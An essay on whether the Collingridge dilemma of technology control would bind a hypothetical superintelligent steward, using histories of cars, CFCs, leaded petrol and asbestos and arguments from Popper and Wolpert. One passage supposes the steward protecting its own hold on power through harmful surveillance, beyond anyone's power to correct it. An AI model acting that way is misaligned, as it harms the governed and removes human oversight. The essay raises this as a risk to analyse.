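# The Collingridge dilemma for a superintelligent steward of technology

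## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and why ask it of a superintelligent steward?

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in governing technology. A society can easily change a young technology, but it knows too little about the effects to say what needs changing. Once the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and named it the "dilemma of control". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his shorter wording of the first half: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

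Writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that few of them engage with the reasoning behind it. That reasoning is more definite than the slogan. Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome by making decisions easy to reverse, but not by better prediction. A superintelligent machine in charge of a civilisation's technology looks like the one thing that might predict well enough to overcome it. To judge whether it would, one has to know exactly what the dilemma claims.

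### The argument and its two horns

Collingridge starts with two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects. Someone must know that the technology does or will do harm, and someone must be able to change it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends looking at knowledge and control separately because a technology can meet one condition and fail the other. Collingridge complains that the two seldom hold at the same time.

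He calls this a dilemma but never writes it out as one. The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, does it for him, twice. One version sorts technologies by age: a technology is either young, when nobody knows what to change, or old, when change costs too much. The other sorts the strategies open to whoever wants control, and it is the more useful of the two:

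1. Either one tries to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, or one tries to control it by reacting to the consequences as they unfold.
2. Early prediction fails, because predictions at that stage are unreliable.
3. Reaction fails, because a developed technology is rigid.
4. So the attempt at control fails, for one reason or the other.

The argument has the form "P or Q; if P then R; if Q then S; therefore R or S", which logicians call a constructive dilemma. This form is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Line 2 is what Collingridge calls the prediction horn, and line 3 is the control horn. Croy rejects line 1. He argues that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that prediction improves gradually with experience.

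Collingridge wrote that control is difficult and quite often impossible, whereas the premises in Croy's reconstruction imply that it always fails. The difference matters when the controller is very capable, because on Collingridge's version such a controller could do far better than people have and still get some technologies badly wrong.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the argument, about time, knowledge and power. The first is that a technology has an early phase and a late one, though Collingridge is vague about where either begins. The second is that knowledge of its effects comes with the late phase, and the third is that some actor outside the technology steers it. They doubt that these assumptions still fit present-day research. The third fits real societies especially poorly, because firms, ministries and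 users all shape a technology at once.

### The motor car in 1908 and after

Collingridge's example is the motor car. He says that in 1908 people could easily have changed its design and how they used it, but they could not have predicted how it would affect society.

British history bears out the first part, since the state kept revising its rules for motor vehicles and so had not lost control of them. *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022) recounts that before 1896 the law in practice kept all motor vehicles off the roads except slow, heavy traction engines. Parliament then admitted lighter vehicles. An Act of 1903 required owners to register them and fix identification to them, and Parliament extended that Act after a Royal Commission reported in 1906. According to Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions*, the Commission's proposals included ending the 20 mph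 limit for light cars and introducing a 12 mph limit in places such as towns, villages and dangerous corners.

People did look for harm, and they found dust. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) printed evidence naming dust as the chief cause of feeling against the car. Hansard (1905) records a member of Parliament asking whether the Commission could consider roadside cottagers who suffered from it, and the minister answering that it could. A year later, another member raised the danger to health, and the minister replied, in Hansard (1906), that he had passed such complaints on to the Commission. The Commission concluded that a well-built road of hard stone would give off far less dust. That was a sensible response to the harm people had found, but it was also a call for better roads, which later helped make the car so hard to do without.

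In American cities, the evidence about cars and pollution was misleading, because the pollution people complained about came from horses. American Heritage cites a 1908 writer who considered New York's 120,000 horses a burden on the city's economy and a danger to life. Critics of the horse wanted to replace it with the "horseless carriage". Anyone assessing the car that year would have counted clean air among its benefits.

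Croy's list of what people could not anticipate includes air pollution, lead in petrol, dependence on a non-renewable fuel and changes in social life. Refiners began adding lead to petrol only in the 1920s, so even the most careful examination of a 1908 car would not have revealed it. Somebody in 1908 might, however, have guessed at congestion by imagining a car for every family, though that would have been a strange thing to imagine at the time.

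In the early 1960s, the British official report *Traffic in Towns* counted 6.6 million cars to 16.4 million families and expected more than four times as many cars by 2010. It also found that most people were just then coming to expect a car of their own. So this knowledge arrived together with the demand for cars that made it hard to act on. *Locked into the car* (2018), a study from ACOLA, Australia's learned academies, describes how mass adoption leaves behind roads, car parks, repair facilities, and social norms that shaped the car industry and were shaped by it. Collingridge calls this process entrenchment. Other technologies, habits and interests come to depend on a technology, so changing it means changing them too.

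### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Collingridge meant more by the prediction horn than that early forecasts are often wrong. His claim rests on a distinction between kinds of not knowing. Wynne (2019) defines risk, uncertainty and ignorance in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP*, a discussion of the precautionary principle. Under risk, a decision-maker knows the possible effects and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, she may know the possible effects but not their probabilities. Under ignorance, she is unaware of some of the key effects, so she does not know which questions to ask.

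A little arithmetic shows why ignorance is in a class of its own. Someone deciding under risk can score an option *a* by its expected value,

$$EV(a) = p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \dots + p_nv_n$$

where each *v* is the worth of one possible outcome of choosing *a*, and each *p* is the probability of that outcome. Under uncertainty the *p*s are missing but the outcomes are there, and she can still compare worst cases, or try a range of probabilities and see whether the ranking of her options changes. Under ignorance the sum is too short. A commissioner in 1906 could have entered dust, speed and accidents, got every number right, and still had no term for lead. Nothing in his sum would have revealed the gap, let alone its size.

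A Bayesian could reply by assigning a probability to "something nobody has thought of", perhaps estimated from the record of earlier technologies that brought surprises. Collingridge had some sympathy with this idea, to the extent that, as Genus and Stirling read him, knowledge about a whole class of similar decisions can help to avoid big mistakes with a new one. But such a probability only supports caution in general, so the commissioner could not have concluded from it that lead should be kept out of petrol.

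Collingridge took his pessimism from Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that no amount of evidence proves a scientific theory true and that science advances by finding and removing its errors. According to Croy, Collingridge extended this view to decisions and denied that anyone can ever justify one. He also thought Bayesian attempts to ease the dilemma's prediction problem were doomed, because early in a technology's life nobody can foresee the possible states of the world that the calculation would have to include. He therefore favored watching for mistakes and choosing decisions that are quick and cheap to correct. He called this property corrigibility and admitted that it usually requires large sacrifices.

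Croy also notices that Collingridge uses "ignorance" in two senses. In formal decision theory, it means being unable to know all possible future states of the world. In the development of a particular technology, it means being unable to predict the consequences well enough to warrant controlling them. This practical ignorance comes in degrees. Croy's example is the electric car of 1990, whose consequences people could surely forecast much better than those of the motor car in 1908. A better forecaster has less practical ignorance, almost by definition. It is far less obvious that any forecaster could list every possible future state, and this matters a good deal when the forecaster is superintelligent.

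### The steward

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe a lasting institution that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make feasible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Nobody can contest the military and economic power of this "dominant institution", and its goals include staying dominant. AI systems do its work. It can keep its goals stable by storing them in whole digital minds, keeping copies in many places, and starting up a fresh copy to judge a hard case or to check that the working systems have not drifted. The three authors think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

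These claims concern feasibility, and all are conditional on AGI. The three say little about how likely anyone is to build such a thing. They are less sure that its goals would stay stable than they are of the rest. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability but concede that they cannot rule out every source of drift.

Their argument requires only AI of roughly human level. Suppose the AIs are superintelligent, far better than people at practically every intellectual task, and the institution decides which technologies a civilisation develops and uses. Such an institution is a steward, and it may be a single AI or a body run by many. Its order is the lasting institutions and values it upholds. No such steward exists, and nobody knows whether one ever will, so the question is whether the dilemma would still bind a steward if there were one.

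One reason to ask is that a steward's failures can't be blamed on short-sighted ministers or rival firms, as people's failures to control a technology often are. A steward has no rivals and sees as far ahead as anything can, so any dilemma it still faces must come from technology itself or from the limits of what anyone can know. A steward is also a single actor outside society, which real societies lack.

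In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI would dramatically improve prediction. It would take in vastly more information, model complex systems more precisely and forecast further ahead. He expects that leaders could then drastically cut the number of "unforced errors" in their plans and would be much less likely to lose their influence by mistake. If he is right, line 2 of Croy's argument is doubtful.

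MacAskill is explaining only why a regime might last, and the mistakes he has in mind are the ones that make rulers lose power. Leaded petrol did harm for decades without bringing down governments. Rulers could foresee every threat to their power and still misjudge how their technologies affect the people they govern. MacAskill reasonably expects forecasting to improve, but he doesn't measure or model by how much. His expectation concerns practical ignorance and leaves open whether the list of possible outcomes can ever be complete. If a regime could last for millions of years, a mistake that its steward never noticed could last as long.

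Human regulators have two ways out of the dilemma, according to *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025): predict as early as possible the futures that a technology might bring, or keep regulation flexible enough to follow what people learn. A steward could go much further with both, and it has four routes to try. It could address the prediction horn by simulating a technology's effects before anyone uses it. It could also address that horn by introducing the technology to a small group and then to larger ones, since the first groups would supply real evidence while few people yet depended on the technology. It could stop innovating, which would avoid both horns for new technologies but leave the control horn for those already in use. Or it could keep every technology reversible, which addresses the control horn but not the prediction horn. The steward would then expect to be surprised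 and try to make sure that it could still back out.

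## Why does control come too late, and which of the causes would a single steward remove?

A steward with uncontested power would remove some causes of late control by being the only one in charge, so the four routes need to deal only with the rest. Most writers take only entrenchment from Collingridge, but Genus and Stirling find three more causes in his work: competition, the dogmatism of experts, and the long lead times and great size of some technologies. The history of particular technologies adds two others. Sometimes nobody knew of the harm, and sometimes people knew but others with money at stake obstructed them.

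The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* concludes that regulators' inaction had harmful consequences, some of which nobody could have foreseen. It also finds many cases in which people plainly ignored warnings. A steward's uncontested power would help far more with ignored warnings than with harms nobody foresaw.

### Ignorance: CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists first made one in 1928, according to *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, a page from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. At the time, home refrigerators used toxic fluids. CFCs were not toxic, did not burn and hardly reacted with anything in the lower atmosphere. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans, foams, air conditioning and cleaning solvents. A careful chemist in 1928 would have judged CFCs safer than the fluids they replaced,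 which was true at ground level.

The harm came from the same property that made them safe. Because CFCs do not react lower down, they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom can then go round a cycle of two reactions:

$$Cl + O_3 \to ClO + O_2 \qquad\qquad ClO + O \to Cl + O_2$$

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can destroy another molecule of ozone, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Chemists proposed a similar cycle for nitrogen oxides only in the early 1970s. In 1974, 46 years after the first CFC, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Even then, not all the effects were known. IGSD's *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* recounts that the scientist Ramanathan warned in 1975 that CFCs are also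 powerful greenhouse gases.

Governments then moved fairly quickly. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and British scientists reported their Antarctic ozone measurements in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the first international agreement to control CFCs. The Open University notes that they acted before anyone had evidence linking the ozone hole to CFCs. Schummer (2020) calls the process unprecedented and still unique in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*.

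The 13 years between the warning and the Protocol went on research, persuasion and diplomacy, and a steward could have saved most of them. The 46 years before the warning would have been harder to save. *Social Control of Technological Risks* classes CFCs among the harms with a newly identified mechanism, and argues that new mechanisms predict trouble for regulators better than new technologies do. But this mechanism was ordinary chemistry, and a superintelligent chemist might have found it decades earlier by asking where a gas goes when nothing breaks it down. A steward would therefore reduce ignorance, but could not eliminate it without being sure of asking every such question.

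### Warnings that interested parties resisted: lead and asbestos

The warnings about leaded petrol came before the product. General Motors wanted to stop its new engine from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early, and its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that tetraethyl lead would do it. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, recount that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. When the Surgeon General raised this with the company, Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

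About a dozen workers who made the additive then died, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted there that the poisoning would develop very gradually, and that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. He described the Collingridge dilemma 55 years before Collingridge's book, and he could already name the harm.

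A committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might yet reveal disease, and it urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next 40 years General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, paid for all the research. American regulators ordered a phase-down in 1973.

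Alcohol was an alternative to lead. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on a blend of petrol and 30 per cent alcohol, and praised alcohol's clean burning, though it was then expensive. By 1925 his employers had invested in lead, and he and his superior publicly denied that any alternative existed.

Asbestos took even longer to control. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* starts with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported injuries to asbestos workers' lungs in 1898. By 1918 the evidence had led North American insurers to refuse these workers cover. In 1930 a government study of 363 workers found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years and in none of those who had done so for less than four. Britain regulated the dust the next year but brought only two prosecutions before 1969. When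 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer, their company's directors tried to suppress the result, but he published it in 1955. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998.

Bartrip disputes this kind of account in *Too little too late*, arguing that hindsight has dominated studies of the early history of asbestos, including the charge that the 1931 regulations came long after people understood the hazard. His argument is reasonable for 1898, when the evidence was thin and nobody had linked asbestos to cancer, but the delay in the decades after 1955 is much harder to excuse.

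Ignorance also caused some of the delay. Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, and factories kept reducing their dust during that time. The people who were sick at any given date had worked in older, dirtier conditions, so managers could say that present conditions were safe. Nobody could prove them wrong for another generation, and by then conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". A steward could not make the disease appear any sooner, but it could refuse to treat missing evidence as evidence of safety.

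The dates divide each delay into the years before anyone gave a warning and the years after it:

| | Made or mined from | Early warning | Main control | Years before warning | Years after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1928 | 1974 | 1987 | 46 | 13 |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1923 | 1922 | 1973 | 0 | 51 |
| Asbestos (UK) | 1879 | 1898 | 1998 | 19 | 100 |

The choice of dates is rough, and the 1898 warning about asbestos concerned only lung injury. But for most of the time in the last column, people who wanted control lacked the power to impose it or the money to prove their case. A steward would have both. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate, from a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, that a Dutch ban on asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have saved some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders.

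However, a steward might have interests of its own, starting with its hold on power. Suppose a method of surveillance protects that hold but slowly damages the mental health of the people being watched. The steward would then have a stake in a harmful technology, as the Ethyl Corporation had in leaded gasoline in 1925, but no surgeon general could call the steward to a conference. The steward would therefore remove the resistance of interested parties only where it is not an interested party itself.

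### Increasing returns to adoption

A technology can also survive when everybody knows of a better one and nobody profits from keeping the worse one. Genus and Stirling connect Collingridge's idea of entrenchment with "lock-in", which the economist W. Brian Arthur described in his 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-in by Historical Events*. In Arthur's account, a technology becomes more useful to each user as more people adopt it, for instance because makers learn to improve it and mechanics learn to repair it.

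Some invented numbers show how this works. Let an old technology have *n* users and a better one *m* users, and let each be worth this much per year to someone who joins:

$$u_{old} = 10 + 0.1n \qquad\qquad u_{better} = 15 + 0.1m$$

With 100 users on the old technology and none on the better one, a newcomer gets 20 from the old one and 15 from the better. She joins the old one, which makes it even more attractive to the next newcomer. Yet if all 100 users had been on the better technology, each would have got 25. Comparing the two expressions shows that a newcomer prefers the old technology whenever *n* − *m* is greater than 50, so once its lead passes 50 users, the lead only grows. An accident in the early years, such as which product reached the shops first, can permanently determine which technology people use.

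Each user is choosing correctly, and none can fix the problem alone. A steward could fix it by ordering everyone to switch on the same day, or by moving only 26 of the 100 users. The better technology would then offer 17.6 and the old one 17.4, so the other 74 would have reason to follow without an order. The steward would have to compensate the first 26 for a while, since they had been getting 20. Markets can sometimes solve the problem too, because a firm that owned the better technology could give it away at first.

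A steward's order to switch would remove the coordination problem completely, but the steward would still have to pay to replace the equipment. Suppose that conversion costs 60 per user and brings each user 5 more a year, so it takes 12 years to pay for itself. A steward that expects to last for millions of years can wait 12, but if a still better technology appears in year six, it faces a second conversion cost before it has recovered the first. To avoid the cost altogether by choosing well at the start, the steward would have to know which technology was better before anybody had used either.

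### Linked technologies

Other technologies can keep a harmful one in use, but they can also force it out. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, did a good deal to remove lead from American petrol. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit them to its new models to meet that year's Clean Air Act. The company had introduced leaded petrol, but had sold its stake in the Ethyl Corporation in 1962. Because lead ruins the platinum in a converter, General Motors now needed unleaded fuel.

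Older cars that ran on leaded fuel stayed on the road, and Needleman and Gee attribute the fall in airborne lead partly to their gradual retirement. Between 1975 and 1984 the amount of lead added to American petrol fell by 73 per cent, so after nine years refiners were still using more than a quarter of the old amount. A steward could have settled the legal argument in a day, but it would then have had to either wait for the cars to wear out or scrap working ones and build replacements.

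Entrenchment is partly physical, especially in buildings, which last longer than cars. Unlike the coordination problem, this part would remain however much power a single steward held. Gee and Greenberg describe a surgeon who trained at the Middlesex Hospital in London between 1966 and 1973, when damaged pipe insulation was shedding asbestos dust into the tunnels underneath. He died at 47 of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. A ban on new asbestos would have left that insulation in place. Gee and Greenberg estimate that removing asbestos safely from Europe's buildings at the end of their lives will cost billions more. A steward's machines might do the work more cheaply than people can, but they would still have to open every wall.

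### Long lead times and large units

Collingridge distrusted technologies that come in large units, take a long time to build, tie up a lot of capital and need special infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Such technologies may be cheap to run once built, but their mistakes take a long time to discover and are very expensive to correct.

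The longer plants take to build and reveal their faults, the more of them a planner orders before learning of a problem. If a planner orders one plant every two years and each takes ten years to build, he will have ordered five by the time the first begins to run. If a fault takes another six years to appear, the total reaches eight. If the units took one year to build and one more to show their faults, he would have ordered only one at the same rate. A steward could wait to order the second plant until the first had run for years, but its citizens would meanwhile go without the electricity that the other plants would have supplied.

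Collingridge also described a "hedging circle." Energy planners think a shortage is worse than a surplus, so they assume generous growth in demand and build for it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, and the forecast comes true. This seems to justify expanding the existing system and neglecting efficiency or smaller sources. Because the circle doesn't require rivalry or greed, a steward could fall into it as easily as a ministry, and perhaps more easily, since everyone would build according to the steward's forecasts.

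Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* uses it as evidence against him. The United States has had one large failure of a commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the article puts the expected deaths from its radiation at zero. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 was far worse, with roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 more expected from cancer. The article still counts civilian nuclear power as a success overall, because its risks are concentrated in a small number of plants, where competent organisations can watch them closely and build in several layers of protection. On this view, large units can make control easier.

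That is a good argument about accidents, and it favours a steward, which could watch its large plants at least as closely. But the article makes exceptions for nuclear waste and for the diversion of material to weapons. It also concerns how safely people run existing plants, whereas Collingridge worried about how hard it would be to give those plants up or redesign them after a mistaken decision to build. Uncontested power doesn't shorten the time a fault takes to appear in a large plant or recover the money spent on it. A steward would therefore still face this cause, unless it chose smaller and more flexible systems and accepted their drawbacks.

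### Competition

Collingridge thought that competing firms and countries end up trying to improve the same technology and stop looking for others. Competition also puts anyone who acts alone on a warning at a disadvantage. Needleman and Gee give the example of Josiah Wedgwood, a British pottery manufacturer troubled by lead poisoning in his factories. Less scrupulous employers could undercut him, so he asked the government to extend the Factories Act of 1833 to the whole industry. Other manufacturers opposed him, and the potteries had no legal controls on lead until 1867.

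A single steward would remove Wedgwood's problem because it could bind every pottery on the same day. It would also not have to rush a technology into use for fear that a rival would get there first. Forethought names alien civilisations as the main exception to a dominant institution's security, and that possibility is remote.

But rivals can also be useful, as the same histories show. In the 1930s, sellers of alcohol fuel had good reason to tell motorists about lead. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl's petrol, which it declared entirely safe for motorists and the public. Ethyl also refused to sell its additive to wholesalers who used alcohol in other fuels. Substitutes for asbestos spread slowly, partly because the industry's cartels held them back, although many American oil refineries had already insulated with mineral wool in the 1940s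 and 1950s. In these cases too little competition prolonged the harm. By ending the race between rivals, a steward would also remove their reason to find fault with each other's products.

### Dogmatism, and the case for many critics

Collingridge's last cause is the dogmatism of experts. He thought experts on an established technology tend to be too optimistic and too technical, and that they serve the large organisations that commission them. Administrative rules make their bias hard to discover. Genus and Stirling list three features of those rules: experts on different sides get unequal funding, a few experts dominate a field, and officials keep important facts secret. Collingridge named the dominance of a few experts the "Kehoe problem", after Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to determine a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

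Kehoe was a toxicologist in Cincinnati who had defended leaded petrol at the 1925 conference. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, calls him the lead industry's designated spokesman. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors funded the laboratory he directed. He compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead was naturally present in people and could not do them much harm. Critics objected that everyone at the plant might have breathed the fumes. So Kehoe went to a farming village outside Mexico City, where he found lead in the villagers and in their food and utensils. He took this as confirmation because he assumed that anything common was natural and therefore safe.

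The correction came from Clair Patterson, a geologist who was measuring the age of the Earth from lead in minerals. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, and after going to great lengths to keep it out, he began to wonder where it came from. He and his colleagues used tuna from the deep Pacific, ancient mummies and cores of Greenland ice to show that people's bodies held about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors' had. When he submitted a paper on this in 1965, the journal asked Kehoe to review it. Kehoe recommended publication because others could then demolish it. The Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute ended their contracts with Patterson, and trustees of his university asked for his dismissal. Patterson testified to a Senate committee in 1966.

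The same thing could happen to a steward, even though nobody would be paying it to favour lead. It would be the leading authority on every subject, the regulator, the source of research money and the judge of which critics deserved a hearing.

Collingridge thought the remedy for dogmatism was to spread power out, following the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *The Science of Muddling Through* (1959), Lindblom argued for small policy changes and for "mutual adjustment", in which the groups that a decision is likely to affect press their own interests and keep adjusting to one another. This prevents some of the worst mistakes of central planning without requiring anyone to understand the whole, because a group that would suffer from a mistake has a reason to notice it, and the others have to take that group into account. Genus and Stirling quote Collingridge as saying that learning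 by trial and error requires "mutual co-ordination between disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto".

The veto matters because the chance to speak may achieve little without one. Henderson argued his case in 1925 and lost. Independence matters too, because in several of these cases the decisive evidence came from people outside the responsible industry. The American doctor Irving Selikoff asked an asbestos manufacturer for its records and, when it refused, used a trade union's instead. He found asbestosis in 339 of 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure. A steward that held all the records could have given him better data, but only on what it had thought to record.

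One objection to Lindblom and Collingridge is that these societies did have many independent groups, yet still took half a century to deal with lead and a century to deal with asbestos. Groups with a veto can also use it to protect harmful things. The pottery owners who thwarted Wedgwood were an interest group with something close to a veto, as were the lead companies that fought the American phase-down as far as the Supreme Court. Collingridge's remedy therefore looks much better as a rule for introducing technologies, where a veto helps to keep mistakes out, than as a rule for withdrawing them, where a veto keeps mistakes in place. A steward could in principle adopt it for introductions only.

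The steward might also try to provide its own critics. Forethought suggests that an AI-run institution could start several copies of a system, give each one different information and have them debate a hard decision, or take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds. The proposal is meant to stop the institution's values from drifting, but it might also catch mistakes about technology. How well it works depends on whether the systems make different mistakes.

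If nine copies are each wrong about a technology's safety 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. If half of each copy's errors instead come from a blind spot that all nine share, the majority will be wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and adding a thousand copies would not bring that figure below 10. Nine copies of Kehoe would have done the same study in Mexico and reached the same conclusion. Patterson did better because he had different instruments and was working on another question.

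A steward could cultivate people and systems as different from itself as Patterson was from Kehoe. To give them a real veto, it would have to give up some of its uncontested power, because a veto it could revoke at will would only be advice. According to Forethought, an institution could preserve for ages the goal that future decisions be made democratically. A steward might hold to a rule about vetoes in the same way, but the rule would have to be part of its design from early on. Without such a rule, a steward would remove the experts' paymasters but make the Kehoe problem worse.

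### The price of each delay

Some effects continue after people have stopped using a technology. With controls on CFCs already in place, the European Environment Agency once forecast that the ozone layer was unlikely to recover fully before 2050. Nearly every country had stopped using leaded petrol by 2012, but Needleman and Gee report that soils and sediments still hold high concentrations of lead. They describe most of lead's effects on children as permanent and largely untreatable. Deaths from mesothelioma in Britain were to peak some 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did. A steward might find better treatments or ways to clean the soil, but it could not restore the years people had already lost.

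A rough sum puts these remaining difficulties in relation to each other. If a technology does harm *h* every year, the total is about

$$H = h\,(D + A + C) + L$$

where *D* is the number of years until someone discovers the harm, *A* the years from discovery to a decision, *C* the years that physical conversion takes, and *L* the harm that continues afterwards. (The sum treats *h* as constant, although in practice it grows with use, which makes late years worse than early ones.) Uncontested power can bring *A* close to zero. It does little about *C* and nothing about harm already done. *D* depends on how much the steward can foresee, and also on who is left to contradict it.

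So a steward could lose through slower discovery what it gains through faster decisions. With leaded petrol, faster decisions could have saved at most 51 years, so only a very long delay in discovering the harm would have made the steward do worse than the Americans did. With CFCs, they could have saved at most 13 years. If the absence of independent critics had delayed the discovery by more than that, people would have been better off under governments that disagreed with each other. A delay that long is plausible, because Kehoe's view of lead prevailed for more than 30 years in a country whose universities and courts he did not control.

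## Are there effects that no predictor could foresee?

A steward with perfect foresight would know of every harm a technology would cause before introducing it, so no harm would go undiscovered for years, and the steward would have little need for critics. Several arguments from philosophy, physics and the theory of computation conclude that nobody, however intelligent, could have such foresight. These arguments prove quite different things, and none proves as much as its strongest statement suggests.

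### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against theories that claim to have found laws of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, quotes the argument in its preface. The core is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
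3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concludes that no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction, so the theories he is attacking fail. His argument applies directly to technology. The car's effects on people after 1908 depended partly on leaded petrol, which nobody had invented by then.

The argument depends on line 2. Popper defends it by saying that, if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". But suppose a chemist in 1908 had predicted leaded petrol in detail, including the compound, the dose and the fact that it stops an engine from knocking. She would have invented it more than ten years before Midgley did. Her prediction is logically possible, and the only contradiction would be to say that people both knew of leaded petrol in 1908 and first learned of it in the 1920s.

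Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes much the same objection. It argues that Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people do not have yet, so by definition nobody has it. The article compares him to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that there will probably be many unforeseen discoveries, but on the basis of experience rather than logic.

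So Popper's argument does not rule out foresight by a superintelligence, but it implies that foreseeing a future technology in detail requires inventing it. A steward that wanted to know how a new fuel would behave among the machines of the next century would have to invent those machines first. This is more feasible for a steward than for a ministry, because the steward could invent far ahead of what it lets people use and check each new technology against its unused designs. Doing so would require more research and leave the steward with a stock of designs that might themselves be dangerous.

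Rough predictions require less knowledge than detailed ones. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. But a rough prediction may leave out the harm. Someone in 1908 could have correctly guessed that chemists would find an additive to make engines run better without foreseeing the lead poisoning it would cause.

Popper argued that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. He admitted that his short argument for this was not a strict proof, but claimed to have one in *The Open Universe*. To predict at noon what it will conclude at one o'clock, a machine would have to finish the hour's work by noon, and the conclusion would then no longer be a future result. A larger machine might predict a smaller one, but then nothing predicts the larger one. This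 limit matters more for a steward than for an ordinary forecaster because, in a civilisation where the steward does most of the research, its own future results are most of the future knowledge.

Popper said he had not refuted every kind of prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his distinction between conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") and unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). He thought science consists mostly of conditional predictions. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and he pointed out that modern society is none of these.

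A steward mostly needs conditional predictions, such as what will happen if people start using a certain refrigerant. The answer depends on what other technologies people are using. The steward controls that, which gives it an advantage over any outside forecaster. It could introduce one technology and hold the rest fixed for a century. This would make society slightly easier to forecast, but people would have to do without whatever the steward held back.

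### Wolpert's theorem

The physicist David Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts from the fact that every forecaster is part of the universe it forecasts. He describes a forecasting device by two functions of *u*, a possible history of the universe. *X(u)* is the device's setup, including its data, its program and the question put to it, and *Y(u)* is its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can infer a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setup guarantees the right answer in every history that contains that setup.

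Now ask the device whether its answer to this very question will be no. Write the truth as +1 if the answer is no and −1 if it is yes. To be right, the device would need

$$Y(u) = -Y(u)$$

and neither +1 nor −1 satisfies this. If the device answers yes, it is wrong, because it did not answer no. If it answers no, it is wrong again. So for every device there is at least one question that it cannot reliably answer.

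Wolpert gives this apparent word game a physical form. Let *H* be the set of all states that the laws of physics allow the universe to be in a year from noon today if the device displays "yes" at noon. We then ask the device whether the universe will be outside *H* in a year's time. The question is about next year and doesn't mention the device, but in a deterministic universe the true answer is yes exactly when the device displays "no" at noon. More computing time doesn't help, and neither does putting the correct answer into the device's program beforehand.

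The proof does not depend on any particular laws of physics. It holds even in a deterministic universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and for machines that could compute things no ordinary computer can. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), which develops the theory further, adds that the limits would hold even for agents who could send information faster than light. Greater intelligence therefore cannot overcome them. The French mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the entire future from the present, and Wolpert concludes that "in a limited sense" Laplace was wrong.

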